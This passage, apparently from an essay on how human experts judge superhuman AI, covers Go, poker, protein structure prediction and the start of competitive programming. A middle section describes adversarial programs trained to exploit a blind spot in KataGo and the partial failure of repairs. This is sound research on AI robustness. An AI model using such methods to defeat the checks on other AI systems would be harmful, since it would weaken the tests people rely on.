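Master's games undermined the principles professionals used to judge moves. One was that invading a corner early is a mistake, because the invader gains a little territory while the opponent builds a wall facing the rest of the board. Master did it repeatedly and won. Ke Jie wrote online that week that computers had shown humanity's ideas about Go, refined over thousands of years, to be wrong. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, also arrived at the early corner invasion during its training. Fanatical Futurist (2026) quotes the South Korean commentator Park Jeong-sang as saying that players have entirely abandoned some moves they once considered common sense.

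These are old expert verdicts that stronger programs later evaluated, as with Nunn's notes on Deep Blue. They are better evidence than the reactions to move 37 because professionals had held them for generations and had plenty of time to reconsider. They also suggest that some of the misjudgement predated AlphaGo and that nobody had been strong enough to expose it.

Silver and colleagues trained a second network, with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's, to predict the moves of strong human players. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first 24 hours of training. A judge who rewarded resemblance to expert play would have picked the weaker program. Silver had already explained at the Wuzhen match that AlphaGo's own games had become the best data available, according to Andy Okun, who reported on the match for American Go players.

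### What professionals learned

Professionals soon began to study with programs of similar strength. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect in more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. For each move, KataGo, a free program much stronger than any person, estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move KataGo preferred. A smaller gap between the two gave the move a higher quality score. Scores hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016–17.

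Players also became more original. Shin and colleagues counted a move as novel if it was the first in its game to produce a sequence that no earlier game in the data had followed. After AlphaGo, novel moves came earlier in the game. They had scored 0.61 points below other moves on the quality index, but they improved by 1.11 points while other moves improved by 0.60, which nearly closed the gap.

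Several results suggest that memorising the program's moves does not fully explain the players' improvement. The moves that differed from KataGo's first choice also improved. So did moves 21 to 50, although by move 21, 99% of games had reached new positions that players could not have memorised. Players also replied better when an opponent had just departed from KataGo's recommendations.

The measure relies on KataGo's evaluations, and in the last few years of the data players were also learning from KataGo. Those who learned to play like it could score too high, the same risk as in Crafty's ranking of the chess champions. KataGo is so much stronger than people that most of the improvement is probably real, but its exact size is less certain.

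Professionals seem to have learned less from watching AlphaGo win than from using such a program themselves. The essayist Henrik Karlsson points out that the improvement began about 18 months after the match with Lee, when Leela Zero appeared. Players could use this free program to analyze any position, with tools that showed the lines it was searching. The timing fits this explanation, but DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero and a set of its games in the same month, so timing can't separate the two influences.

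Go players can play better moves without understanding why they are better. Michelle Kim's article for MIT Technology Review, *AI Is Rewiring How the World's Best Go Players Think* (2026), reports that professionals train to reproduce the programs' moves as closely as they can, even when they don't understand the reasoning. As a result, openings have become more alike. This is compatible with the novelty that Shin and colleagues found, because players can abandon the old sequences early and still all play the same new ones. Lee, who retired in 2019, told Kim that copying moves from an answer key is no longer art.

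It is hard to say how much of this is copying. According to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*, the moves of Shin Jin-seo, the current world number one, match the program's choice more than 37% of the time. But about 40% of professionals' moves matched KataGo's first choice in the data of Shin and colleagues, which mostly predate strong programs. A match rate alone is therefore poor evidence of copying. The two figures may cover different stages of the game, so they don't show that Shin Jin-seo copies less than his predecessors. Nobody seems to have tested directly how well professionals can explain the moves they have adopted, for instance by asking them to predict when a recommended move would stop working.

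Shin Jin-seo's 2–1 win over KataGo in a July 2026 handicap match gave some idea of how much a decade of study had helped human players. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that he needed the handicap because people can no longer compete with the top programs on even terms. He started each game with two extra stones on the board, worth about 18 points according to Live in the Future, and had five hours, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move. He lost the first game, and in the Korean newspaper 이데일리's *AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다* (2026), he attributed his recovery to playing his own Go instead of imitating AI.

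### A weakness that an amateur could exploit

Three years earlier, in early 2023, Kellin Pelrine, an American one level below the top amateur rank, achieved a result that looks much more impressive on paper. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program, without a handicap and without a computer's help during play.

He was using a weakness that another program had found. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, including Pelrine, had trained an attacking program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings strong enough to beat any professional, yet ordinary amateurs could beat the attacker. It won by steering the game into a rare kind of position that KataGo badly misjudged. KataGo typically rated its win as nearly certain until shortly before it lost. Giving KataGo much more time to search made the attack succeed less often but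 did not stop it.

In these positions, unlike in most others, a competent player can see the danger while KataGo's evaluation is still wrong. Checking with a second engine might not have helped, because other top programs shared the weakness. The amateurs who won the 2005 freestyle chess tournament looked for places where their engines disagreed, but that method fails when the engines make the same mistake.

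Repairs have only partly worked. KataGo's developers added examples of the attack to its training. In 2024 Tom Tseng, Pelrine, Gleave and others tested that defence and two of their own. Each stopped some of the known attacks, but newly trained attackers won 91% of games against the version trained on the added examples, 81% against a version that had gone through nine rounds of training against successive attackers, and 78% against one built on a different type of network. Most of the successful attacks exploited new variants of the original weakness.

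A program that has played millions of games against itself and outclasses every professional can still have such a flaw, because its rating averages over the games that opponents actually play. If a flaw comes up in one ordinary game in 10,000 and the program always loses that game, its rating against an equal opponent falls by less than a tenth of an Elo point, which no practical series of games would detect. But an opponent who knows how to reach the position can do so nearly every time. AlphaGo Zero's training had given a small hint of such gaps, as the program learned late to handle ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners meet in their first lessons. A high rating therefore shows that a program is strong on average, but not whether it plays soundly in positions that its usual opponents never produce.

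### The four dates for Go

- **(a) Parity: March 2016,** when AlphaGo beat Lee 4–1. Five games can't establish a precise lead, and Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, prefers 2017. But Lee was among the very best players, and Master's results ten months later make it unlikely that the win was luck.
- **(b) The best humans stop competing: May 2017,** with Ke Jie's 3–0 defeat. The 60 online losses had made the result likely by January, but those were fast games.
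- **(c) Unaided judgement becomes unreliable: between March 2016 and January 2017.** Professionals could not tell who was ahead in game 2 against Lee, but they recognised serious errors in games 4 and 5. By January Master was winning with openings that their principles condemned. The judging window was therefore at most about ten months, and close to zero for openings and for saying who was ahead. The positions that Pelrine exploited are an exception, because people could still judge those better than the programs years later.
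- **(d) External check: yes.** Go suits this better than chess, since the half point in the usual scoring rules out nearly all draws, and even two nearly perfect programs will produce a winner. As in chess, the result does not explain any single move, and it gives no warning of a flaw until some opponent finds it.

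## Poker: where watching a hand never settled who played well

Chess and Go players, and any expert judging their moves, can see the whole board, but poker players hide some of their cards from each other. In Texas hold'em, the form researchers have studied most, each player gets two private cards and shares five public ones, which the dealer turns up in stages with betting at each stage. A player who won't match a bet folds, giving up the hand without showing his cards.

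### Why one hand proves little

Suppose two players are in the last round of betting. The pot holds 100 chips, and he bets another 100. She has a middling hand that beats a bluff and loses to anything else. Calling risks 100 chips to win 200, so it is profitable if more than a third of his bets in this spot are bluffs. She calls, and he turns over the better hand. Her call was still good if 40% of those bets are bluffs, but bad if 20% are, and a single hand is almost no evidence either way.

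His side of the hand is just as hard to grade. If he bets only with strong cards, opponents learn to fold, and if he bluffs too often, they learn to call. In this simplified case, his best strategy is to bluff at random, just often enough that a third of his bets are bluffs. Brown and Sandholm write in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that, in general, the value of an action depends on the probability of playing it. An observer can't see that probability. To distinguish this player from one whose bets are bluffs 45% of the time, an observer would need to see about 130 such bets, with the cards revealed every time.

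### How many hands it takes

The alternative is to count winnings over many hands. Researchers measure them in thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. Professionals consider an edge of 50 mbb per hand sizeable, and a player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb per hand.

Luck swamps edges of that size. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, simulated a million hands of two-player no-limit hold'em, in which players may bet any amount up to all their chips. The result of a hand had a standard deviation of 25.96 chips with a big blind of 2, or about 13 big blinds. That is 260 times the edge in question. To have an 80% chance of detecting an edge δ at the usual 95% confidence level, when the standard deviation per hand is σ, one needs about

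n = (2.8σ/δ)² = (2.8 × 13 / 0.05)² ≈ 530,000 hands.

In 2017, four professionals playing all day against the program Libratus took 20 days to play 120,000 hands. At that pace, 530,000 hands would take nearly three months.

AIVAT, which Burch and colleagues introduced, reduces this number by removing luck that a computer can identify. Before a card is dealt, AIVAT estimates the average value of the tested program's position over all the cards that could come. It estimates the value again once the card is known. If the card raised the value from 2 big blinds to 10, AIVAT subtracts 8 from the result. It corrects in the same way for the program's own random choices, such as whether to bluff, because researchers know their probabilities. It also averages over all the private cards the program could have held while the opponent acted the same way.

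The estimates can be poor without favouring either side, because each correction averages zero over the possible outcomes. Poor estimates only remove less luck. Crafty's ranking of the chess champions had no such protection against bias in the program's evaluations. In the simulated hands, AIVAT cut the standard deviation to about 4 big blinds, even with estimates from a very crude model of the game. With that standard deviation, the example needs about 51,000 hands, or nine days of play for the four professionals.

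### The matches

| Contest | Game | Hands | Program's result (mbb per hand) | Statistical strength |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Polaris, 2007 | two players, fixed bets | 3,990, each dealt twice | about level | no significant difference |
| Claudico, 2015 | two players, no limit | 80,000 | −91 | borderline |
| DeepStack, late 2016 | two players, no limit | 44,852 | +486, using AIVAT | 95% interval of ±40 |
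| Libratus, January 2017 | two players, no limit | 120,000 | +147 | p = 0.0002 |
| Pluribus with five professionals, 2019 | six players, no limit | 10,000 | +48, using AIVAT | p = 0.028 |
| Five copies of Pluribus with one professional, 2019 | six players, no limit | 10,000 | +32, using AIVAT | p = 0.014 |

Here p is the probability that a program with no edge would do at least this well by luck.

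Carnegie Mellon University's poker program Claudico played four leading specialists in Pittsburgh. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (Ganzfried, 2015) explains that the organisers dealt each hand twice with the cards reversed, so that both sides got the same luck. The humans finished $732,713 ahead in play money, which the university described as a statistical tie. In the Los Angeles Times' *Artificial intelligence bot vs. the poker pros* (2015), Tuomas Sandholm, who led the project, insists that it was a draw, while Doug Polk, one of the four, shakes his head. Polk was probably right, because the humans' margin was nearly twice what professionals call sizeable, but the match was too short to confirm it.

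Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) tested their program, DeepStack, against 33 professionals, 11 of whom finished the requested 3,000 hands. Three of those 11 ended ahead in chips, but by AIVAT's estimate DeepStack beat all 11, ten of them by a statistically significant margin. One of the three had won 87 mbb per hand by the chip count but was losing 411 by AIVAT's estimate. A player's own results over 3,000 hands could therefore badly mislead him about how he was doing.

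DeepStack's huge average margin doesn't show that it was stronger than Libratus. Only the top three of its 11 opponents earned prizes, and two of the 11 lost more by AIVAT's estimate than they would have by folding every hand. Brown and Sandholm, who built Libratus, point out that these professionals did not specialise in the two-player game. Libratus's four opponents did, and it beat each of them. They found weaknesses in its strategy by trying unusual bet sizes, but each night Libratus computed better replies to some of the sizes they had used most, so a weakness they found one day might be gone the next.

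The evidence for Pluribus is weaker. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm used a one-sided test, which checks only whether Pluribus won. The stricter two-sided test, which Moravčík and colleagues used for DeepStack, checks for a difference in either direction and would raise the p-value from 0.028 to about 0.055. Still, Pluribus came out ahead in both experiments, against opponents who had each won more than a million dollars at poker.

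### The most a perfect opponent could win

Match results also depend on who the opponent is, a weakness that playing more hands can't fix. Someone who always throws rock in rock-paper-scissors breaks even on average against an opponent who picks at random, however many rounds they play, but would lose every round to an opponent who noticed the habit.

Exploitability measures this directly. For a two-player game in which the players take turns in each seat, so that perfect play breaks even on average, it is

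exploitability(s) = the maximum, over all opposing strategies t, of u(t, s),

where u(t, s) is the average amount that t wins per hand from s. Picking at random in rock-paper-scissors has an exploitability of 0, and always throwing rock has an exploitability of 1 stake per round. To calculate it for a poker program, a computer works through every situation that can arise. The program's known probabilities determine how likely each hidden hand is, and from that the computer finds the most profitable reply. No step requires an opinion about good poker.

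Limit hold'em, where the rules fix the size of every bet, has about 3 × 10¹⁴ decision points. In 2011 researchers found a fast enough way to calculate how exploitable a strategy is in a game of that size. In January 2015 a team at the University of Alberta published Cepheus, a strategy for the two-player limit game with an exploitability of 0.986 mbb, meaning that a perfect opponent would win an average of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand against it. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) justifies the word "solved" with the example of a perfect opponent who plays 200 hands an hour, twelve hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. With a standard deviation of 5 big blinds per hand, a perfect opponent with an edge of 1 mbb would still be behind at the end about one time in 20.

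The same calculation showed that the older programs had not always moved closer to perfect play, even though each year's best entries beat their predecessors. Alberta's 2009 program lost 19 mbb to Cepheus, compared with 22 for its 2008 program, but its exploitability was higher, at 441 compared with 267. Polaris, which narrowly beat a team of professionals in 2008, had an exploitability of 235.

Cepheus also settled arguments among experts. Strong players had disagreed about whether the dealer should ever open by matching the big blind instead of raising, which Cepheus does 0.06% of the time. Some strong players, as dealer, made the last permitted raise of the first round with a wide range of hands. Cepheus almost never does, even with a pair of aces. Other near-perfect strategies might differ on such details, and a habit that is wrong against a perfect opponent can still make money against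 a weak one. But players hadn't settled these questions themselves, despite years of play with large sums of money at stake.

### Weaknesses that the matches had missed

No-limit hold'em has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, far too many for an exact calculation. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, found a way to set a minimum instead. Their test, local best response, plays against a program while reading its probabilities for every hand it might hold:

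1. After each of the program's actions, the test updates the likelihood of every possible hidden hand. If the program would make a certain bet with aces far more often than with sevens, seeing that bet makes aces more likely.
2. For each bet the test could make, it computes how often the program would fold and how often the test would win if both players then checked to the end.
3. It picks the most profitable action and plays on. Its average winnings over many hands are the result.

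The test plays by the ordinary rules, so it can't win more on average than a perfect opponent would. Its average winnings are therefore a lower bound on exploitability.

In the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, fewer than 24 mbb per hand separated the top three programs in any of their matches. Lisý and Bowling tested the second- and third-placed programs and two older entries, and each lost more than 3,000 mbb per hand, over four times what a player loses by folding every hand. Most of the loss came from treating similar hands as identical, a shortcut all four programs used to make the game small enough to solve. The third-placed program was less exploitable than the second-placed one, although it had lost to it in the competition.

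These numbers don't mean that always folding is better poker, because anyone can beat a player who always folds, while beating these programs so heavily required access to their probabilities. The size of the weaknesses still surprised researchers, who had been comparing programs by their results. An attacking program later exposed KataGo's blind spot in Go in a similar way.

A low score on the test is harder to interpret. The test lost at least 350 mbb per hand to DeepStack, which suggests that DeepStack lacked the older programs' flaws. But it also lost 536 mbb per hand to a program with restricted bet sizes, which a perfect opponent under the same restriction could have beaten by 90. With six players, even the definition is less useful, because a strategy that can't lose in a two-player game has no such guarantee against more opponents.

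### What professionals take from solvers

Professionals now study with solvers, programs that approximate perfect play for a chosen situation. The player enters the public cards, the pot, the bet sizes to consider and the hands each side might hold. The solver returns how often to bet, call or fold with each hand, and what each choice is worth on average. Nobody can memorise the answers for every situation, so players look for patterns they can apply at the table.

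This is assisted judgement, and it lets players evaluate single decisions, which they could not do by watching a hand. A player can find out that her call was worth half a big blind more than folding, even though it lost. But the answer depends on the hands she assumed her opponent might hold, and if he never bluffs, the solver's recommended call loses money. The output also contains frequencies and values but no reasons. Pluribus, for example, often opens the betting in a new round after only calling in the previous one. Brown and Sandholm report that this contradicts folk wisdom and that Pluribus does it far more than professionals do. Experts who copy this play still have to work out why it makes money.

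### Language models and other games

Language models have become capable poker players. *Can Large Language Models Master Complex Card Games?* (2025) found that they came close to strong specialised programs, though the language models took longer to act. *PokerSkill* (2026) reports that language models can play at expert level without extra training or a solver.

Tests of these models can repeat the old mistake of using too few hands. In *Implicit Strategic Optimization*, a 2026 paper on long-horizon decisions in poker, each model played 100 hands against Slumbot, the program that came second in 2016. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, won 2.8 big blinds per hand, while the far larger GPT-5 won 0.12. If results varied as much from hand to hand as they did for Burch and colleagues, each average has a 95% margin of error of about 2.5 big blinds, so the test can't show which of the two plays better.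 The small model's score is also about 55 times what professionals call a sizeable edge, which is itself a reason to doubt it. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) offers a common standard through a public service where developers can test their programs against an agent that has beaten Slumbot.

Programs for other games with hidden information have proved easier to beat. Brown and Sandholm noted in 2019 that people had learned to beat the programs that first defeated top players at the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft 2. They suggested this may be because the training methods, unlike those for two-player poker, were not guaranteed to converge to an unbeatable strategy.

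### The four dates for poker

- **(a) Parity: 2007–2008 for two-player limit hold'em,** when Polaris narrowly lost to professionals and then narrowly beat them. In the no-limit game it came between Claudico's loss in May 2015 and Libratus's win in January 2017, and with six players by 2019.
- **(b) The best humans stop competing: January 2017** for two-player no-limit and 2019 for six players, with the second date less certain because the margins were small and the matches short.
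- **(c) Unaided judgement becomes unreliable: before parity.** Professionals can recognise a gross blunder, such as folding an unbeatable hand. For close decisions there was probably never a judging window, since a hand doesn't reveal the probabilities that make a play good or bad. The evidence is mostly indirect, from long-standing disputes that Cepheus settled, rather than from tests with planted errors.
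- **(d) External check: yes.** Winnings over enough hands show who is better against particular opponents. Exploitability covers all opponents, but researchers can calculate it exactly only for limit hold'em and smaller games. In two-player no-limit they have lower bounds, which can prove that a strategy is weak but not that it is sound.

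## Protein structure: where experiment is the judge

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and most proteins fold into a particular three-dimensional shape that largely determines what they do. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from genes, but measuring the shape is slow. In the most common method, a crystallographer grows crystals of the protein, fires X-rays through them and builds a model that fits the resulting map. This can take years, so since the 1970s researchers have also tried to predict the shape from the sequence. A laboratory can settle whether a predicted shape is right by measuring the protein, whereas poker players can argue for years about a close decision.

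### A contest with sealed answers

Since 1994 researchers have tested their methods every two years in CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. The organisers collect the sequences of proteins whose structures a laboratory has solved but not released, or is about to solve. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* reports that predictors then have three weeks to return their models, and that the targets are harder on average than a newly solved structure picked at random. The assessors don't know whose models they are scoring.

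The main score is the global distance test, or GDT. A program lays the prediction over the measured structure and compares the positions of one carbon atom in each amino acid. As *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* defines it, the score averages four percentages:

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4,

where P₁ is the percentage of these atoms within 1 ångström (Å) of their measured positions, P₂ the percentage within 2 Å, and so on. An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, and neighbouring atoms of this kind sit 3.8 Å apart along the chain. A model with 74% of its atoms within 1 Å, 92% within 2 Å, 96% within 4 Å and 98% within 8 Å scores 90. So a very good score still leaves room for a quarter of the atoms to be more than 1 Å off. GDT also ignores the side chains, the parts of the amino acids that stick out from the backbone and do much of a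 protein's chemistry.

### What people added before 2020

CASP has separate entries for automatic servers and for groups that may use human judgement. The servers had a few days for each target, and the human groups could look at the servers' models before submitting their own. Comparing the two therefore showed how much people could add to the programs' output. By 2006 most human groups added little. The best server that year beat all but two human groups on proteins with known relatives.

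Untrained people could help too, given the right tools. In 2008 researchers at the University of Washington released Foldit, an online game in which players pull and twist a protein chain while a program scores each shape by its estimated energy. Players clearly beat the laboratory's own software on five of ten proteins with unpublished structures. The software tended to get stuck, while players were more willing to make a shape temporarily worse to reach a better one. In 2011 players produced a model of an enzyme from a monkey virus within three weeks, after crystallographers had failed to solve its structure for more than a decade. The model was accurate enough for the crystallographers to solve the structure with their existing X-ray data.

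The players had help with their judgement, because the program scored every shape and the final check was against X-ray data. Without such help, experts can spot crude faults in a finished structure, such as overlapping atoms, but they can also accept a structure that is badly wrong. In 2001 the crystallographer Geoffrey Chang published the structure of MsbA, a transport protein in bacteria. A home-made program had swapped two columns of data, which inverted the map Chang's team used to build the model. The reviewers accepted it, and the team published further structures with the same fault. Some biochemists could not reconcile the structure with their own experiments, but the error came to light only in 2006, after a Swiss laboratory published a conflicting structure of a related protein. Chang then retracted five papers. The case shows that specialists could miss a gross mistake for five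 years, though one case can't give an error rate.

### AlphaFold 2 and the score of 90

DeepMind, the company behind AlphaGo, first won CASP in 2018 with AlphaFold, whose models were still well short of laboratory accuracy. AlphaFold 2 was a new design. It compares a protein's sequence with those of related proteins in other species, because two positions that tend to change together in evolution are often in contact. A neural network trained on known structures then uses these comparisons to predict the coordinates of every atom.

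In the 2020 contest, CASP14, AlphaFold 2 reached a median GDT of 92.4. Assessors also use Z-scores, the number of standard deviations by which a model beats the average entry. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* reports an average Z-score of 2.65 for AlphaFold 2 and 1.00 for the runner-up, and that nearly two-thirds of AlphaFold 2's predictions were comparable in quality to experimental structures. DeepMind had entered as a human group and intervened by hand on some targets, but it later reached the same accuracy automatically.

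John Moult, who co-founded CASP, had informally treated a GDT of about 90 as comparable with an experimental result. A score of 100 is unrealistic because even careful measurements of the same protein differ. Proteins flex, and neighbouring molecules in a crystal push them slightly out of shape. The threshold applies to the backbone of a single protein. A predicted structure can pass it and still have errors in the few atoms that matter to a drug designer.

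### When the prediction corrected the experiment

X-ray detectors record the strength of each diffracted ray but not its phase, the timing of the wave. Crystallographers need both to compute a map of the protein's electron density, and they often recover the phases by starting from a model that already resembles the protein. If the model is badly wrong, the calculation usually fails, so using a prediction as the starting model also tests it. *AlphaFold two years on* describes structures that researchers solved this way with AlphaFold predictions after every starting model from known structures had failed.

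Andrei Lupas, a biologist in Tübingen, had spent about ten years trying to solve the structure of a membrane protein for which his group had X-ray data. The group solved it in half an hour using AlphaFold 2's model from the CASP14 contest. Lupas was also one of the contest's assessors. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) describes the program's models as often essentially indistinguishable from experimental structures.

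AlphaFold 2 scored poorly on a target called T1029 when its prediction was compared with a structure from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), a method that estimates distances between atoms of a protein in solution. *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* reports that researchers then used the prediction to reanalyse the raw NMR data and arrived at a revised structure that did better on independent quality checks. For two other targets, the predictions fitted the NMR data at least as well as the experimenters' structures did. For a fourth, T1027, a protein that moves a great deal, the experimenters' structure fitted better.

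CASP's reference answers thus depend partly on how people interpret the measurements, so a correct prediction can lose points if that interpretation is wrong. In this case, the raw data could still show whether the prediction or the reference answer was right. If the laboratory had kept only its finished model, T1029 would probably have remained on the record as one of AlphaFold's failures.

### What is still hard

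DeepMind did not enter CASP15 in 2022, but most of the leading groups used modified versions of AlphaFold 2. The largest gains were in predicting complexes, where several protein chains fit together. For RNA, a relative of DNA that also folds, groups that relied on human expertise and older methods beat those that relied on deep learning.

By CASP16 in 2024, the assessors considered predicting the fold of a single compact unit of a protein nearly solved. Antibodies bound to their targets remained difficult because an antibody and its target have no long shared evolutionary history, so AlphaFold's main clue is missing. The best group succeeded on a little over 60% of these cases, without using AlphaFold as its main tool. RNA predictions were still poor when no similar structure was known.

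CASP17 held its meeting in Rome in November 2026. 毛 and 杨 (2026) reported in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took first place in several categories, including single chains, antibody complexes, and working out how many copies of each chain a complex contains. The team's system runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects among their candidates. It also came first at estimating the accuracy of other models without seeing the answer. Rankings don't show how accurate the winners were, so they can't be used to measure how far the hard categories have improved since 2024.

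### Trusting predictions that nobody will test

Laboratories have published roughly 250,000 structures in half a century. DeepMind has released about 200 million predictions, and Axios' *Zuckerberg's Biohub unveils AI "world model" of proteins* (2026) describes a newer atlas with 1.1 billion. Experimenters will never check more than a tiny fraction of these, so AlphaFold estimates the error in its own predictions.

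The best known is pLDDT, which gives each amino acid a value from 0 to 100. It predicts the result of another comparison with experiment, the local distance difference test. For each amino acid, that test takes the distances to its neighbours in the measured structure, calculates the share that the model reproduces to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å, and averages the four shares. During training on known structures, the program could calculate this score for its own output, and part of the network learned to predict it. DeepMind then compared predicted and actual scores and found that the predictions were as likely to be too high as too low. Their correlation with the actual scores was 0.76, so pLDDT accounts for a little over half of the variation in accuracy.

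A second estimate, the predicted aligned error (PAE), is the error in ångströms to expect at one amino acid when the prediction and the true structure are aligned at another. Suppose a protein has two rigid parts joined by a flexible link. If each part has a pLDDT of 95 and the PAE between them is 25 Å, the shape of each part is probably right, but their predicted arrangement is almost meaningless.

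*AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions with crystal data that laboratories had deposited in late 2021 and early 2022. For a baseline, it used pairs of structures of the same protein in two crystal forms.

| Confidence (pLDDT) | Median error | Positions off by more than 2 Å |
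| --- | --- | --- |
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Baseline: same protein, two crystal forms | 0.3 Å | 5% |

The score clearly sorts good regions from bad ones, but even at the highest confidence, the typical error was twice the difference between two crystals, and one position in ten was off by more than 2 Å. Terwilliger and colleagues tested whether AlphaFold might be right where it disagreed with a published structure, as some researchers had suggested. They computed 102 maps without using the published structures. Those structures matched the maps with an average correlation of 0.86, compared with 0.56 for the predictions. T1029 was therefore an exception, at least among proteins in crystals.

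Side chains had more errors. Of those that AlphaFold predicted with moderate or high confidence, 20% differed from the published structure (baseline 6%) and 7% clearly contradicted the data (baseline 2%). Amino acids that the original papers had singled out for discussion, often because of their function, were wrong as often as the rest. A drug might touch ten side chains, and if each had an independent 7% chance of being wrong, about half of such binding sites would contain at least one error. Errors probably cluster, which would lower that share, but a chemist would still want an experiment before relying on the details.

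Inspecting a predicted structure would not help much in finding its errors. Crystallographers treat unusual bond angles and side-chain shapes as signs of a mistake, and the predictions had fewer of them than the measured structures. Of the predicted side chains, 0.2% had outlying shapes, compared with 1.5% in the published structures. A reviewer who relied on these signs would tend to prefer the prediction, even where it was wrong.

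AlphaFold 2 does not take account of drugs, metal ions or chemical modifications, so even a confident prediction may show a shape that the protein no longer has once a drug binds. For proteins that switch between two folds, it often predicts only one, with fair confidence. Scores for complexes also have to be converted before they can be read as probabilities. *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality* (Elofsson, Sagadinov and Viliuga, 2026) fits a curve to convert each raw score into the chance that the contact between two chains meets a set quality standard. The fit depends on complexes with known structures, so it could mislead for kinds of complex that laboratories have rarely solved.

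A system that predicts structures well may still give poor confidence estimates. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested general-purpose coding agents on structure prediction. The agents did reasonably well when they could search databases, but were barely better than chance at choosing the best of their own attempts. AlphaFold's confidence estimates work because its developers trained and checked them against many thousands of measured structures.

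### Designed proteins go back to the laboratory

A designer starts from a purpose, such as binding to a protein that causes inflammation, and proposes a protein that has never existed. No laboratory already has an answer to check the design against, so somebody has to make the protein and test it.

In November 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported laboratory tests of this kind. GPT-6.2, a general-purpose model, designed the shapes of small proteins to bind five targets. Specialised programs then supplied the amino acid sequences and selected the candidates to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) bound, with at least one success for every target. 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) contrasts this with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program. Changing part of an existing protein was much easier.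 When the models redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibodies, 128 of 182 versions still bound.

Three months earlier, Anthropic had let its Claude models run whole design campaigns using specialised programs. Shanehsazzadeh (2026), in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, reports that 354 of 1,320 designs (27%) bound. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) puts the usual rate at 10 to 15%. These rates depend heavily on the target (Claude's ranged from 0 to 90% across individual targets), so comparing campaigns with different targets is risky.

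The results also show how well anyone can predict, before the test, whether a design will bind. Of the designs Claude ranked first for each target, 49% bound, so its ranking was informative, but its top choice failed about half the time. People have not done better. In an open competition to design binders for a protein called RBX1, 9 of 245 new designs worked, compared with 28 of Claude's 90, though some entrants may have submitted designs they thought unlikely to work, since failure had little consequence for them.

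Two outside laboratories made and tested Claude's designs without knowing which model had produced them or how it had ranked them. *Twist independently evaluated Claude's AI-designed protein binders* reports that one of the two, Twist Bioscience, spent under three weeks on 1,260 designs. The largest design campaigns had taken 48 hours, each with a computing budget of $50,000, so checking the designs took up to ten times as long as producing them. One target clumped together during the tests, and the laboratories could not score any of the 120 designs against it. The tests showed that 354 proteins stick to their targets, but nobody measured the shape of any design, so it is still only a prediction that they bind in the way Claude intended.

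### The four dates for protein structure

- **(a) Parity: November 2020,** when AlphaFold 2 matched experiment on most single proteins at CASP14. Compared only with people who also predict from the sequence, the first AlphaFold could claim parity in December 2018.
- **(b) The best humans stop competing: by 2022** for single proteins, when the leading groups were building on AlphaFold. For RNA and for antibody complexes, expert groups with other methods were still ahead in some categories in 2024.
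- **(c) Unaided judgement becomes unreliable: before parity.** Experts could reject a crude model on sight, but the MsbA case suggests that they could not reliably vouch for a plausible one. Since 2020 the usual visible signs of error have become less useful still. For fine detail there was probably never a judging window, though nobody seems to have tested this with planted errors.
- **(d) External check: yes.** Experiment can test any single prediction in principle, but it takes from weeks to years, depends on the conditions in the crystal or test tube, and sometimes needs correcting itself. For nearly all predictions, people rely on confidence scores instead, which are only as good as their record on proteins that laboratories have measured.

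## Competitive programming: tests decide, and tests can be wrong

A laboratory takes weeks to test a designed protein, but a programming contest checks an entry in seconds. Contestants receive a problem with exact rules and write a short program that must give the right answer for any valid input. The organisers run it on inputs the contestants can't see, and a computer checks the results, so nobody has to read the code.

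### How contests keep score

Every program must also finish within a time limit, usually a few seconds, and for many problems this rules out the obvious method. Suppose the task is to find the two closest values in a list of 200,000 numbers. Comparing every pair takes about 20 billion steps, which is too slow. Sorting the list first and comparing only neighbours takes a few million. The hidden tests have to include some very long lists, or the slow program will pass too.

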